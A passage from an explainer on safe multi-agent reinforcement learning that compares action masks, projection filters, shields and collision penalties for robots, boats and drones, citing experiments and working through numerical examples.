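Masking clearly beat replacement on Seeker and Walker, but on the quadrotors it made almost no difference. PPO alone failed on Walker because breaking the power limit ended the run, and more than 92% of possible commands break it. When the researchers removed the limit, PPO did slightly better than the ray mask, but it exceeded the old limit almost all the time. On Walker, the generator mask took 1.6 times as long to compute as PPO alone, and the ray mask took 2.7 times as long. The distributional mask took about 170 times as long, so the researchers left it out.

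All three masks need a convex safe region, meaning that any command between two safe commands is also safe. A robot facing a pillar may be able to steer left or right but not straight ahead. A convex mask has to exclude one side, and if the shorter route is on that side, the robot can never take it. Stolz and colleagues also tested only single agents.

### Different commands with the same effect

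Projection can reach the best safe command, but it can make that command hard to learn. In the speed example, it turns both 1.2 and 2.0 m/s into 0.8 m/s. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. Suppose the best speed is 0.6 m/s and the policy currently asks for 1.5 m/s. The robot drives at 0.8 m/s. Asking for 1.4 or 1.6 m/s produces the same result, so training gives no signal that the robot should slow down. The filter would permit 0.6 m/s, so this loss is a learning gap.

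Markgraf and colleagues compare putting the projection in the environment with putting it in the policy. When it is in the environment, the learning algorithm receives the original command and its consequences, and must learn the filter's effect from data. When it is in the policy, the algorithm treats the corrected command as the policy's output and computes gradients through the projection. They prove that the best achievable return is the same either way.

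For some algorithms, the whole course of learning is also the same. A2C, for example, uses a stochastic policy and a critic, a network that estimates future reward from the state alone. Both placements therefore produce identical updates if they start with the same parameters.

TD3 is different. Its policy is deterministic, and its critic estimates the value Q of each command, so the policy can follow the slope of Q uphill. With the projection in the environment, the true Q is flat above 0.8 m/s. A learned critic is never perfectly flat, though, and its errors may leave a slope that leads back to the safe range. With the projection in the policy, the slope is

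dQ/du = dQ/da · da/du, with a = min(u, 0.8).

Above 0.8 m/s, da/du is zero, so no gradient reaches the policy through the action, regardless of how accurate the critic is. With more than one dimension, only the gradient component perpendicular to the edge of the safe region disappears, so training can still adjust the command along the edge.

The usual remedy in the environment is to subtract w‖u − a‖² from the reward, where w is a weight. With u = 1.5, a = 0.8 and w = 1, this penalty is 0.49, and it shrinks as the policy lowers its command towards 0.8. In principle, the penalty doesn't change the best return, because a policy that proposes only safe commands never incurs it.

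When the projection is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't restore the missing gradient. One existing remedy adds the squared distance between the original and corrected commands directly to the policy's training loss, but this pulls commands only as far as the edge of the safe region. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a second critic that estimates the future penalties that follow from the uncorrected command. This critic can push the policy into the interior of the safe region.

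They tested all of these on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives TD3's average return over seven training runs, using the best of four weights for each remedy.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
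| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the projection in the environment worked better than putting it in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Both remedies for the policy helped on all four tasks, and the better of the two matched or beat the penalised environment each time. But picking the best weight after the fact makes the remedies look better than they are, and individual results varied widely. Training with the projection in the policy also took about 4 to 12 times as long.

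The reward penalty had mixed effects. For the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut the filter's interventions from 194 to 46 per run and raised the return. On the pendulum and building tasks, every weight lowered TD3's return. On the obstacle task, where the best commands usually lie at the edge of the safe region, a weight of 2 lowered the return to −48.1 and increased the filter's interventions from 84 to 97 per run. The best weight also depends on the algorithm. With A2C, a weight of 0.5 improved the pendulum's return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 only improved it to −156.

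### Three drones and no safe command

Two drones in the safe set always have a safe pair of commands, since both can brake, but they may not have one if a third drone is nearby.

Suppose three drones can move only along a line. Drone A hovers while B approaches from the left and C from the right, each at 1 m/s and 1.3 metres away from A. Any two of them could avoid each other. If B brakes and A backs away, they never get closer than 0.8 metres. But A can't back away from both B and C. Each of them needs a metre to stop, which leaves 0.6 metres between them, and A needs half a metre on either side.

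The projection problem has no solution here. For A and B, h is 0.3, so with κ = 1 their accelerations towards each other must add up to −0.7 m/s² or less. The same limit applies to A and C. Any acceleration by A that helps satisfy one constraint makes the other harder to satisfy by the same amount, so B and C would have to brake by a total of 1.4 m/s², but their combined maximum is 1 m/s². A larger κ would make the problem solvable for the moment, but the collision would still be unavoidable. Researchers use the term "leaky corner" for a region like this, where every pair is safe but the group as a whole is not.

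*Safe multi-agent motion planning via filtered reinforcement learning* (Vinod, Safaoui and colleagues, 2022) corrects the commands of all the drones by solving one central optimisation problem. The method assumes that this problem always has a solution, which was true in all 500 simulated runs from random starting positions. No drones collided in these runs. All the drones reached their targets in 80.6% of the runs, and in the rest they deadlocked. Each drone used a policy trained for a single drone, so it had never learned to make room for others. The researchers also flew six Crazyflie drones with this filter.

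### Letting constraints give way

Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, dealt with missing solutions by making the constraints soft. They extended Safe DDPG, a single-agent method that learns from random moves how commands affect safety in the next step and then projects unsafe commands. Their version solves

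minimise ‖a − u‖² + ρ · (ε₁ + ε₂ + …),

where constraint j may be exceeded by εⱼ ≥ 0 and ρ is the price of doing so. If ρ is high enough and a safe solution exists, the result is the same as with hard constraints. If none exists, the agents get the least bad commands. In the example with three drones, B and C would brake fully and still miss their constraints by a total of 0.4 m/s².

The researchers trained three simulated agents for 8,000 runs, with ten random seeds. When the agents started in safe positions and were not disturbed, no collisions occurred under either hard or soft constraints. The researchers then made the task harder by starting the agents in unsafe positions or pushing them at random after each step.

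| | No filter | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe starts: collisions in training | 174,267 | 27,210 | 3,977 |
| Unsafe starts: collisions in testing | 1,387 | 137 | 53 |
| Unsafe starts: reward | −94 | −84 | −136 |
| Random pushes: collisions in training | 194,844 | 112,190 | 3,899 |
| Random pushes: collisions in testing | 1,500 | 678 | 41 |
| Random pushes: reward | −92 | −90 | −87 |

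Soft constraints cut collisions in training by about 98%, both with random pushes and with unsafe starts. They had no clear effect on the reward with random pushes, but with unsafe starts the reward was much lower.

The comparison is a little unfair to hard constraints. With them, the optimisation problem had no solution at some point in 20.9% of runs with unsafe starts and 56.7% of runs with pushes, and the filter then failed to correct the agents' commands. A simple fallback such as braking might have prevented some of the collisions in those runs. The printed algorithm also adds exploration noise after the correction, which could make a safe command unsafe again.

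### Learning to stay out of crowds

A better approach is to avoid situations in which constraints conflict. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* trains agents to do this. It defines a conflict range, beyond which an agent can stay safe from another whatever the other does. For Crazyflie drones moving in two dimensions, where they can also swerve, the range is 1 metre. Training penalises an agent when more than one other agent is within this range and approaching. A single neighbour brings no penalty because the filter can handle a pair. If several are nearby, the filter deals only with the most urgent one.

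The researchers leave the filter off for the first half of training, then gradually increase the required distance from zero. This keeps the agents from becoming too cautious early on, but they can collide during training, so it has to be done in simulation.

In tests with eight simulated drones, all reached their goals and none came within 0.5 metres of another. A competing method that learns its barrier function from data also got every drone to its goal, but the drones were too close in 9.1% of the recorded data. With a standard hand-designed barrier function, 93% of the drones reached their goals, and they were too close in 8.8% of the data.

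Three real Crazyflie drones also flew through two shared waypoints to their landing places. They took 12.95 seconds with the layered method and 25.29 seconds with a policy trained without the filter. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that the others were using, so that drone had to come round again.

Another simulation separates the effects of the filter and the penalty. Each of six drones had to reach three waypoints, and all of them flew with the filter on, regardless of how they had trained.

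| Training | Waypoints reached | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 2.11 | 21.9% |
| Filter, no penalty | 2.33 | 16.9% |
| Filter, penalty for each correction | 1.74 | 6.9% |
| Filter, penalty for crowding | 2.42 | 15.1% |

The conflict rate is how often a drone had several others within its conflict range. Most of the improvement came from training with the filter, and the crowding penalty added only a little. A penalty for each correction, much like the one Markgraf and colleagues tested, kept the drones apart best, but they reached the fewest waypoints.

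Air taxis are harder to keep apart because they can't stop in the air. In a simulation of eight taxis merging into one corridor, the layered method reduced average travel time from 676 to 451 seconds compared with training without the filter or penalty. Near-collisions fell from 0.055% to 0.021% of the recorded data. Where two corridors crossed, travel time fell from 987 to 661 seconds, but near-collisions barely changed, from 0.058% to 0.056%. The method guarantees safety only for pairs of taxis, and some near-collisions still occurred in both scenarios.

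### Back to a short list

Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, avoid the optimisation problem by searching a few candidate commands. Their wheeled robots have laser scanners that measure the distance to the nearest object in each of 36 directions ahead. Before a robot moves, the program predicts where the command would take it and checks that a safety disc around that position lies within the free space the scanner detects. If it doesn't, the program tries the original speed and 80% of that speed, each combined with turning rates that point the robot towards clear directions. It then picks the safe candidate closest to the original command.

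With the screening, the robots never collided in 100 simulated trials per setting. When they had to get within 1 metre of their targets, 99% of trials succeeded with the screening and 68% without it, and 31% of the unscreened trials ended in a collision. When they had to get within 0.3 metres, the success rates were 95% and 52%, and 45% of the unscreened trials ended in a collision. Four real robots also completed the task without colliding.

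Xiao and colleagues' description doesn't support their claim that the screening guarantees zero collisions. The scanner shows where other robots are now, not where they will be after the step. The candidates don't include stopping, and the paper gives no rule for when none of them is safe. A hundred trials without a collision also can't rule out rare collisions.

Larger teams stayed free of collisions but finished less often. The success rate fell from 88% with five robots to 68% with eight, and every failure was a timeout. Robots parked near the targets after arriving, and the screening kept the others from squeezing past them.

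## Censoring compared with collision penalties

Censoring requires a model or sensor that shows which actions are unsafe, while a collision penalty requires only a signal that a collision has happened. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) reports that most studies of multi-agent learning treat safety as a penalty in the reward. A designer who uses a penalty has to choose its size.

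### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a shortcut gains an agent g points compared with the safe route, but leads to a collision with probability p. If each collision costs C points, the shortcut is worth g − pC more than the safe route on average. The agent is better off on the safe route only if

C > g/p.

With g = 2 and p = 0.01, the penalty has to exceed 200. If the agent earns 10 points for reaching its goal, that is twenty times the goal reward.

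The same reasoning applies to whole policies. Let N(π) be the expected number of collisions per run under policy π, without discounting. The safe optimum beats every policy that collides if

C > (J(π) − J*_safe) / N(π) for every policy π with N(π) > 0.

When the agents go together at the crossing, they gain one point and collide once, so the penalty C has to exceed 1. In a finite team problem where the agents see the full state, some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy avoid collisions, because the best policy needs no randomness and there are only finitely many policies without randomness. A large enough penalty therefore need not lower the safe optimum. But to calculate that penalty before training, the designer would have to know the safe optimum and the collision risk of every higher-scoring shortcut. To build a mask, the designer only needs to know whether an action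 could lead to a collision.

If the collision penalty is too small, an agent will risk a collision to take a shortcut. With a penalty of C = 200, for example, it still takes a shortcut worth 2 points that has a 0.9% risk of collision. If it takes 100 such shortcuts, it has about a 60% chance of colliding at least once.

Discounting raises the required penalty further when the collision comes long after the decision. For a collision 20 steps later, the penalty in the example must exceed 245 at γ = 0.99 and about 1,650 at γ = 0.9.

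### Why large penalties are hard to learn from

Suppose the designer sets C to 300 to be safe. The shortcut is now worth 2 − 3 = −1 on average, so the agent should avoid it. But 99 tries out of 100 earn 2 points, and the other one loses 298. An agent that tries the shortcut 100 times has a 37% chance of never colliding, in which case it would reasonably conclude that the shortcut is worth +2. Because the results vary so much, the agent needs about 900 tries, including about nine collisions, to estimate the average to within about one point.

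A single collision can also distort the estimate in the other direction. If a Q-learning agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, one collision lowers the shortcut's Q-value from 2 to −28. The agent then avoids the shortcut and collects little data that could correct the estimate. This does no harm if the shortcut is too dangerous, but the same thing can happen to a move with a collision risk of only 0.1%, which is worth 1.7 points on average even at this penalty. Early in training, agents steer badly and collide often, so almost any movement can look worse than standing still.

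The designer also has to decide how many collisions end a training run. Yanes Luis and colleagues explain that this choice matters when an agent learns from a memory of past experiences. The agent learns little about its actual task if collisions fill the memory, but with too few stored, it rarely replays one and goes on colliding.

### Who pays for a collision

With several agents, the designer must also decide which ones to penalise. Suppose robot A is in the centre of the crossing and robot B hits it. If both lose C points, both lower their estimates of the value of entering the centre, although only B could have prevented the collision. Both may then learn to wait. Penalising only B requires a rule for assigning fault, such as right of way, and a program that can apply it.

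When the team shares one reward, a collision between two of ten robots also lowers the reward by the same amount for the other eight, and training attributes part of that drop to whatever those eight were doing at the time.

The required penalty also changes as the agents learn. At the crossing, A gains one point by going at once. The more often B waits, the less likely A is to collide, so the penalty must be larger to make A wait. If B goes forward in nine runs out of ten, a penalty just above 1.1 is enough. If B waits in nine runs out of ten, the penalty must exceed 10, and if B waits in 99 out of 100, it must exceed 100.

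### What the direct comparisons found

Three sets of experiments directly compare censoring with collision penalties. The size of the difference depends a lot on how many of the available actions are forbidden.

A boat on open water can usually go in any direction, so censoring removes few of its actions. Yanes Luis and colleagues trained one boat on Lake Ypacaraí with censoring and another with a penalty of one point for each attempt to move onto land. Both used noisy networks to explore. In missions where the pollution didn't change, the censored boat's training reward was about 20% higher than the penalized boat's.

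That figure is biased in favour of censoring, because only the uncensored boat could lose points for collisions. If both boats had sampled the same places, but the uncensored boat had also tried to enter the shore three times, its reward would have been three points lower.

The amount of information left uncollected at the end of a mission is a fairer measure, since it doesn't include the penalty. In tests from 100 starting points, the uncensored boat also found effective routes and dealt with the shoreline by itself. Yanes Luis and colleagues report that censoring improved results by 8% in these missions, but they don't specify the measure. The uncensored boat made 2.75 times as many moves that revealed almost nothing new as the censored one.

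Censoring had a clearer effect on the speed of learning. In longer missions with changing pollution, both boats learned to patrol the lake well, but the censored one needed half as many training runs. Yanes Luis and colleagues suggest that the uncensored boat had to learn where the shore was before it could improve its sampling. They tested only one penalty, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

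The difference is far greater when most actions are invalid. In the strategy game used by Huang and Ontañón, an agent first picks a unit to command by choosing a cell on the map, and usually only two cells contain a unit it can use. A random choice is therefore valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 × 4 map and 0.35% of the time on a 24 × 24 map. Huang and Ontañón compared masking with penalties of four sizes, including zero, for each invalid action. The table shows the average return at the end of training, over four runs.

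| Map | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.3 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40.0 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 40.0 |

A penalty of 0.01 did as well as the mask on the smallest map, though penalised agents took 14% of the training time to reach the target return, compared with 9% for masked agents. No penalty worked on the larger maps. Masked agents found their first reward within 0.08% of the training time on every map, while penalised agents needed between 0.4% and 3.4%.

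On the smallest map, the largest penalty was too large. Agents trained with it found a reward about as early as the agents with smaller penalties, but by the end of training they had learned to avoid the penalty by giving up the task, so they made no invalid choices and collected nothing.

An invalid choice in this game only wastes a turn, so the experiment tests exploration more than safety. A boat with three of its eight headings forbidden is unlikely to show a gap this large.

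ElSayed-Aly and colleagues studied collisions between two robots on four grid maps. Each robot earned 100 points for reaching its target and lost 1 for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other robot. In separate tests, the researchers varied the collision penalty. With independent Q-learning, where each robot ignores the other's learning, raising the penalty did not reliably eliminate collisions, and the robots took many more steps to reach their targets. On two maps, MIT and SUNY, they learned to give up on reaching their targets. With CQ-learning, which takes the other robot into account where conflicts occur, collisions fell quickly at a fairly low penalty but still didn't reach zero.

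The next table compares shielded and unshielded robots after training. Each entry gives steps, reward and collisions.

| Map | Independent, no shield | CQ, no shield | CQ, central shield | CQ, regional shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 30.4, −10, 20.3 | 8.7, 90, 0.4 | 7.0, 94, 0 | 7.3, 94, 0 |
| Pentagon | 46.6, −19, 11.6 | 11.0, 89, 0.2 | 12.1, 88, 0 | 13.2, 85, 0 |
| MIT | 20.8, 77, 0 | 42.9, 30, 0.9 | 28.4, 74, 0 | 30.0, 38, 0 |
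| SUNY | 34.8, −160, 72.6 | 14.0, 85, 0.3 | 12.0, 88, 0 | 14.0, 84, 0 |

The collision counts are probably totals over ten test runs, because otherwise the rewards would have to be much lower. If so, the CQ-learners without a shield collided in at most about one run in eleven, so they had already learned from the penalty to avoid most collisions. The central shield removed the remaining collisions and raised the reward on three maps.

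The simplest method, independent learners with only a collision penalty, did best on the MIT map. These robots didn't collide in testing and needed fewer steps than any of the shielded robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues didn't test independent learners with a shield, so we can't tell whether a shield would have slowed them down.

In another experiment, teams of four simulated particles lost only one point per collision. Over 20,000 training runs, unshielded particles collided 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in another, while shielded particles never collided. In the second task, the unshielded particles also earned more reward. They averaged less than one collision per run, so the penalties reduced their reward only slightly, and what they gained by colliding probably outweighed the penalties.

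### Penalties that adjust themselves

Lagrangian methods spare the designer the choice of a penalty. They tune λ, the price of a collision, during training, as described earlier. After measuring the current policy's expected cost J_c, the algorithm updates

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)),

where d is the permitted cost and η is a small step size.

To see whether this finds the right policy, compare two quantities. The first, P*, is the best return of any policy that respects the limit. The second is what the method can reach by tuning the price:

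D* = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J(π) + λ(d − J_c(π))].

D* is never lower than P*, and the difference between them is called the duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for a single agent, so these methods have a sound theoretical basis in that case.

With several agents, the gap can be positive. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove this for a class of games in which a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. Teams with a shared reward belong to this class. In their counterexample, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the team receives the following reward:

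| | Agent 2 picks 1 | Agent 2 picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 picks 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 picks 2 | 2 | 4, with a cost of 1 |

Agents 1 and 2 independently pick action 2 with probabilities x and y, so the expected reward is 3 − x − y + 3xy and the expected cost is xy. The expected cost may not exceed ½, and the best choice within that limit is x = y = √½ ≈ 0.71, which gives an expected reward of about 3.09.

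No penalty weight λ leads the agents to this solution, because for any fixed λ the penalised reward is highest when neither agent randomises. Both agents always pick 2 when λ is below 1, which breaks the limit, and always pick 1 when λ is above 1, which earns 3. At λ = 1, these two policies have the same penalised value of 3.5, so D* = 3.5. A Lagrangian method may therefore return a policy that earns less than 3.09, or one whose cost is twice the limit.

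A central controller could toss a coin to decide whether both agents pick 1 or both pick 2. The expected cost would be exactly ½ and the expected reward 3.5. Independent agents can't do this without a shared coin. If each tosses its own, they mismatch half the time and the expected reward drops to 2.75. A single agent can close the duality gap by mixing whole policies. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that a team also has no duality gap if its set of policies is convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set.

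*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that the gap found with small tables persists when the agents' policies have adjustable parameters, as neural networks do. Alatur and colleagues acknowledge that Lagrangian methods have performed well in some experiments with cooperative teams, but these results came without guarantees.

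One proposed alternative is to let the agents take turns. Starting from a policy that respects the limits, each agent works out its best permitted change while the others stay fixed, and the agent with the most to gain makes its change. The process stops when no agent can gain much by changing alone. The resulting policy always respects the limits but may not be the best one that does. In the example, the process could stop when both agents always pick 1, since neither can improve on 3 by changing its policy alone. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) removes the need for turns by having agents solve a series of easier problems close to their current policies, for which the duality gap is zero.

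### When no collision is allowed

The counterexample depends on permitting some cost. If the limit d is zero, any λ above 1 makes "both pick 1" the best choice, which is also the best permitted one. But banning collisions causes a different problem, which *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So et al., 2025) explains. Costs are never negative, so with d = 0 the term J_c − d is never negative either. Every collision raises λ and nothing lowers it, so the adjustable penalty eventually becomes too large. Policy updates grow with λ, and training becomes unstable.

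One widely used program for this method sets the step size for λ to only 10⁻⁷. Zhang and colleagues point out that λ then stays close to its initial value, so the "self-adjusting" penalty is effectively fixed. When they raised the step size to 0.003, the method did worse than all the others in tasks with three agents.

Their own method, Def-MARL, avoids multiplying the collision cost by anything. It introduces a target z for the total cost of the task, which is the negative of the return. The policy receives z as an input and learns to minimise

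max(worst safety violation, task cost − z).

The agents then look for the smallest z they can meet safely. At the crossing, going together has a cost of 4 and giving way has a cost of 5. Suppose the violation is 0.5 for a collision and −0.5 for a safe run.

| Target z | Both go | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | max(0.5, 0) = 0.5 | max(−0.5, 1) = 1 |
| 5 | max(0.5, −1) = 0.5 | max(−0.5, 0) = 0 |

With a target of 4, the policy selects a plan that collides, but its score is above zero, which shows that no safe plan meets the target. With a target of 5, giving way scores 0 and is the better plan. Because z is subtracted rather than multiplied, a large z doesn't inflate the updates.

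Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with three fixed penalties and three Lagrangian variants on eight simulated tasks. Small penalties led to low task costs but frequent safety violations, while large ones led to safe behaviour with high task costs. In one task, three agents had to pass through a corridor and cover three goals. Agents trained with a small penalty left one of the three behind, and agents trained with a large penalty ignored the goals. Agents trained with Def-MARL covered all three goals. Across the eight tasks, Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious alternatives and had much lower task costs, using the same settings for every task.

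The method still doesn't rule out collisions. In six tasks with three agents, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for a whole run. The method depends on a network's estimate of future violations, so the designer adds a safety margin. In one task, 93.4% of agents stayed safe without a margin, at an average cost of 0.102. The widest margin kept every agent safe but raised the average cost to 0.127. A policy trained with eight agents also worked with 512, of which 99.5% stayed safe and two or three per run did not.

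In tests with three real drones, Def-MARL completed the corridor task from all 16 starting positions. A planner that optimised each drone's path separately succeeded in 62.5% of the tests. A central planner failed every test, often because it left drones on the wrong side of the corridor.

Du and colleagues' method, SS-MARL, allows a limited number of collisions. The agents update their policies one after another in small steps, each chosen to raise the reward while keeping the expected number of collisions within the limit. If an update breaks the limit, the next step ignores the reward and only reduces collisions. In a task with two agents and two obstacles, Du and colleagues compared limits of one and six collisions per agent per run. Under both limits, the agents used most of the collisions they were allowed. The stricter limit led to longer, safer routes and slower learning.

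The next table compares SS-MARL, which sets a limit of one collision per agent, with InforMARL, whose collision penalty is half the goal reward. Agents in both methods see equally far and exchange information through similar networks. Each entry gives the reward, the team's collisions per run and the share of runs in which every agent reached its goal.

| Agents | SS-MARL | InforMARL |
|---|---|---|
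| 3 | 2,606; 2.1; 100% | 2,323; 3.9; 98% |
| 6 | 4,892; 4.1; 93% | 3,477; 11.7; 52% |
| 9 | 3,622; 7.0; 3% | −3,161; 14.0; 0% |

InforMARL's reward function includes its collision penalties, so the other two figures are fairer to compare. SS-MARL also does better on those, especially with six agents. Du and colleagues report that a larger penalty did not make the agents safer and stopped their rewards from converging. SS-MARL's agents still averaged about 0.7 collisions each per run, which is within the limit but would be unacceptable for most real vehicles. When a policy trained with three agents controlled 96, more than 90% of runs succeeded, with fewer than five collisions per agent.

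A limit on the total cost can also be hard to interpret. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that these methods usually limit a discounted sum, and that it isn't obvious what this implies for the original safety rule. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a collision, so a limit of 0.15 would permit a policy that is certain to crash at that step.

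### What penalties do better

Penalties can work where a mask lacks the information it needs. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it couldn't see. The pillars stood in roughly the same place in every run but drifted by up to 15 mm, and the arm received no information about their size. A filter that depends on the pillars' current position and size would be useless here. But the simulator had the pillars' positions during training and could include them in the reward, and the arm learned to go around the pillars.

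The kind of penalty made a big difference. A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside an obstacle, so an arm that loses points for every step learns to pass the obstacle as closely as it can. Hao therefore added a second penalty that starts 80 mm from a pillar's surface and grows as the arm gets closer. All the arms were trained with pillars of 30 mm radius. The last two columns show how often the arms reached the goal without a collision.

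| Reward | Closest distance to a pillar | Success, 30 mm pillars | Success, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Collision penalty 0.2, plus distance penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Raising the collision penalty to 25 times its original size had no clear effect. Raising it to 50 times helped on average, but only two of ten arms still succeeded in more than half of their runs with the largest pillars, compared with all 30 arms with the distance penalty.

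The extra clearance made the paths about 19% longer. The arm also keeps about 78 mm from a pillar's centre whatever the pillar's size, so its clearance from the surface shrinks from 48 mm for pillars with a 30 mm radius to 23 mm for those with a 55 mm radius. A mask based on the pillars' usual positions, with a wide margin, wouldn't have needed to detect them either, but Hao didn't test one.

Penalties can also reflect that some accidents are worse than others. A mask only sorts actions into permitted and forbidden, so it can't rank them when every action is dangerous. Suppose a boat loses 5 points for scraping a buoy and 500 for ramming another boat. If it must choose between certainly scraping the buoy and a 10% risk of ramming the boat, the expected losses are 5 and 50, so it should scrape the buoy.

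A policy trained with a collision penalty learns to avoid collisions itself. By the end of training, the uncensored boat on Lake Ypacaraí had learned where the shoreline was and needed no separate component to keep it off the land. A policy trained with a mask doesn't learn this, because the agent never experiences the collisions that the mask prevents.

### Charging agents for corrections

An override can be combined with a penalty for the agent whose action it corrects. The shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues do this, with a penalty of one point in the example with two robots in a row of cells. The penalty signals to the robots that the action is dangerous without requiring a collision.

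This charge can be far smaller than a collision penalty. If a robot proposes an unsafe action a and the shield carries out b instead, the robot receives the same outcome as if it had proposed b, minus the charge. Any charge above zero therefore makes b the better proposal. The gain g and the collision risk p don't affect this, because the shield never carries out a. Like the penalty on projected commands, the charge doesn't lower the best return of a single controller with a perfect filter.

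With several learners, it is again hard to assign blame. If both robots at the crossing choose to go, the shield has to stop only one of them, and the safety rule doesn't determine which. Suppose the shield picks one at random, and each robot counts only its own delay in the current step. If B always goes and A also chooses to go, A is stopped half the time. Each time, it loses one point for the delay plus the charge c, so its average loss is (1 + c)/2. If A waits, it loses one point, so waiting is better for A when c is above 1. B faces the same choice, so both may learn to wait at a crossing that the shield would have made safe.

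The simulated drones trained with a penalty for each correction were similarly cautious. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues always used their shields with the penalty, so their results don't show how much it contributed to the robots' performance.

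## Policies that depend on their mask

A mask alone, unlike a penalty for each correction, gives an agent no incentive to avoid unsafe actions, so the agent's policy may be safe only while the mask is on.

Suppose that two boats trained with the same mask but started from different random weights. Just below the shore, their networks give these Q-values:

| | Boat 1 | Boat 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North (land) | 3.0 | −0.7 |
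| East | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| South | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| West | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Choice with the mask | East | East |
| Choice without the mask | North | East |

The two boats have learned matching values for the three permitted directions from experience. Neither boat ever went north, so the value each assigns to north is arbitrary. The boats behave identically in any test with the mask on, but the first one runs aground when the mask is removed.

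A masked policy-gradient agent has the same problem, because the score of a forbidden action gets no gradient of its own. Suppose a robot has a wall to the north. After training, exp(score) is 27 for east, 2 for south and 1 for west, but still 4 for north. The robot goes east 90% of the time with the mask, but if the mask is removed, it drives into the wall with probability 4/34, or about 12%. Over 20 such steps, it has a 92% chance of hitting the wall at least once.

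### Taking the mask away

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask in their strategy game and then tested them without it. Each run lasted up to 200 steps.

| Map | Return with mask | Return without mask | Steps spent choosing an invalid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents had still learned something about which cells were valid. On the largest map they chose a valid cell in up to 50 steps per run, compared with less than one if they had chosen at random. They also did far better on the three larger maps than agents trained with penalties. But an invalid choice in this game only wastes a turn, while a robot that made 150 invalid moves in 200 steps would soon fail.

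*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tests removing the shield on six grid tasks, two of which involve avoiding moving robots. The agents trained with a shield for 1,000 runs before losing it. When the shield was removed all at once, they broke the safety rule 502 times on average after learning, compared with 1,023 times for agents that never had a shield. When the shield instead acted with a gradually falling probability, they broke the rule 5 times on average. The gradual method works because the agents occasionally take an unsafe action and receive the penalty, so it requires some accidents during training, 27 on average, compared with none for agents that kept the shield.

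With continuous commands, the result depends on whether the agent was penalized for corrections. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a simulated drone to follow a figure eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. The return measures only how closely the drone follows the path, with a maximum of 250.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
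|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the drone relied on the filter to correct its commands and flew badly without it. With a penalty of 10 or more, its commands worked without correction. Drones from every group still broke the limits once the filter was off, but those with larger penalties did so less often.

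The first row shows the reverse problem. A drone trained without a filter followed the path less closely once a filter was added, because it kept trying to leave the permitted area. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) also finds that agents trained with a shield outperform agents that receive one only after training, since the shield may contradict what an agent learned without it. Designers should therefore usually train with the mask they intend to use, and should plan to keep any mask used in training.

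### What agents forget without a mask

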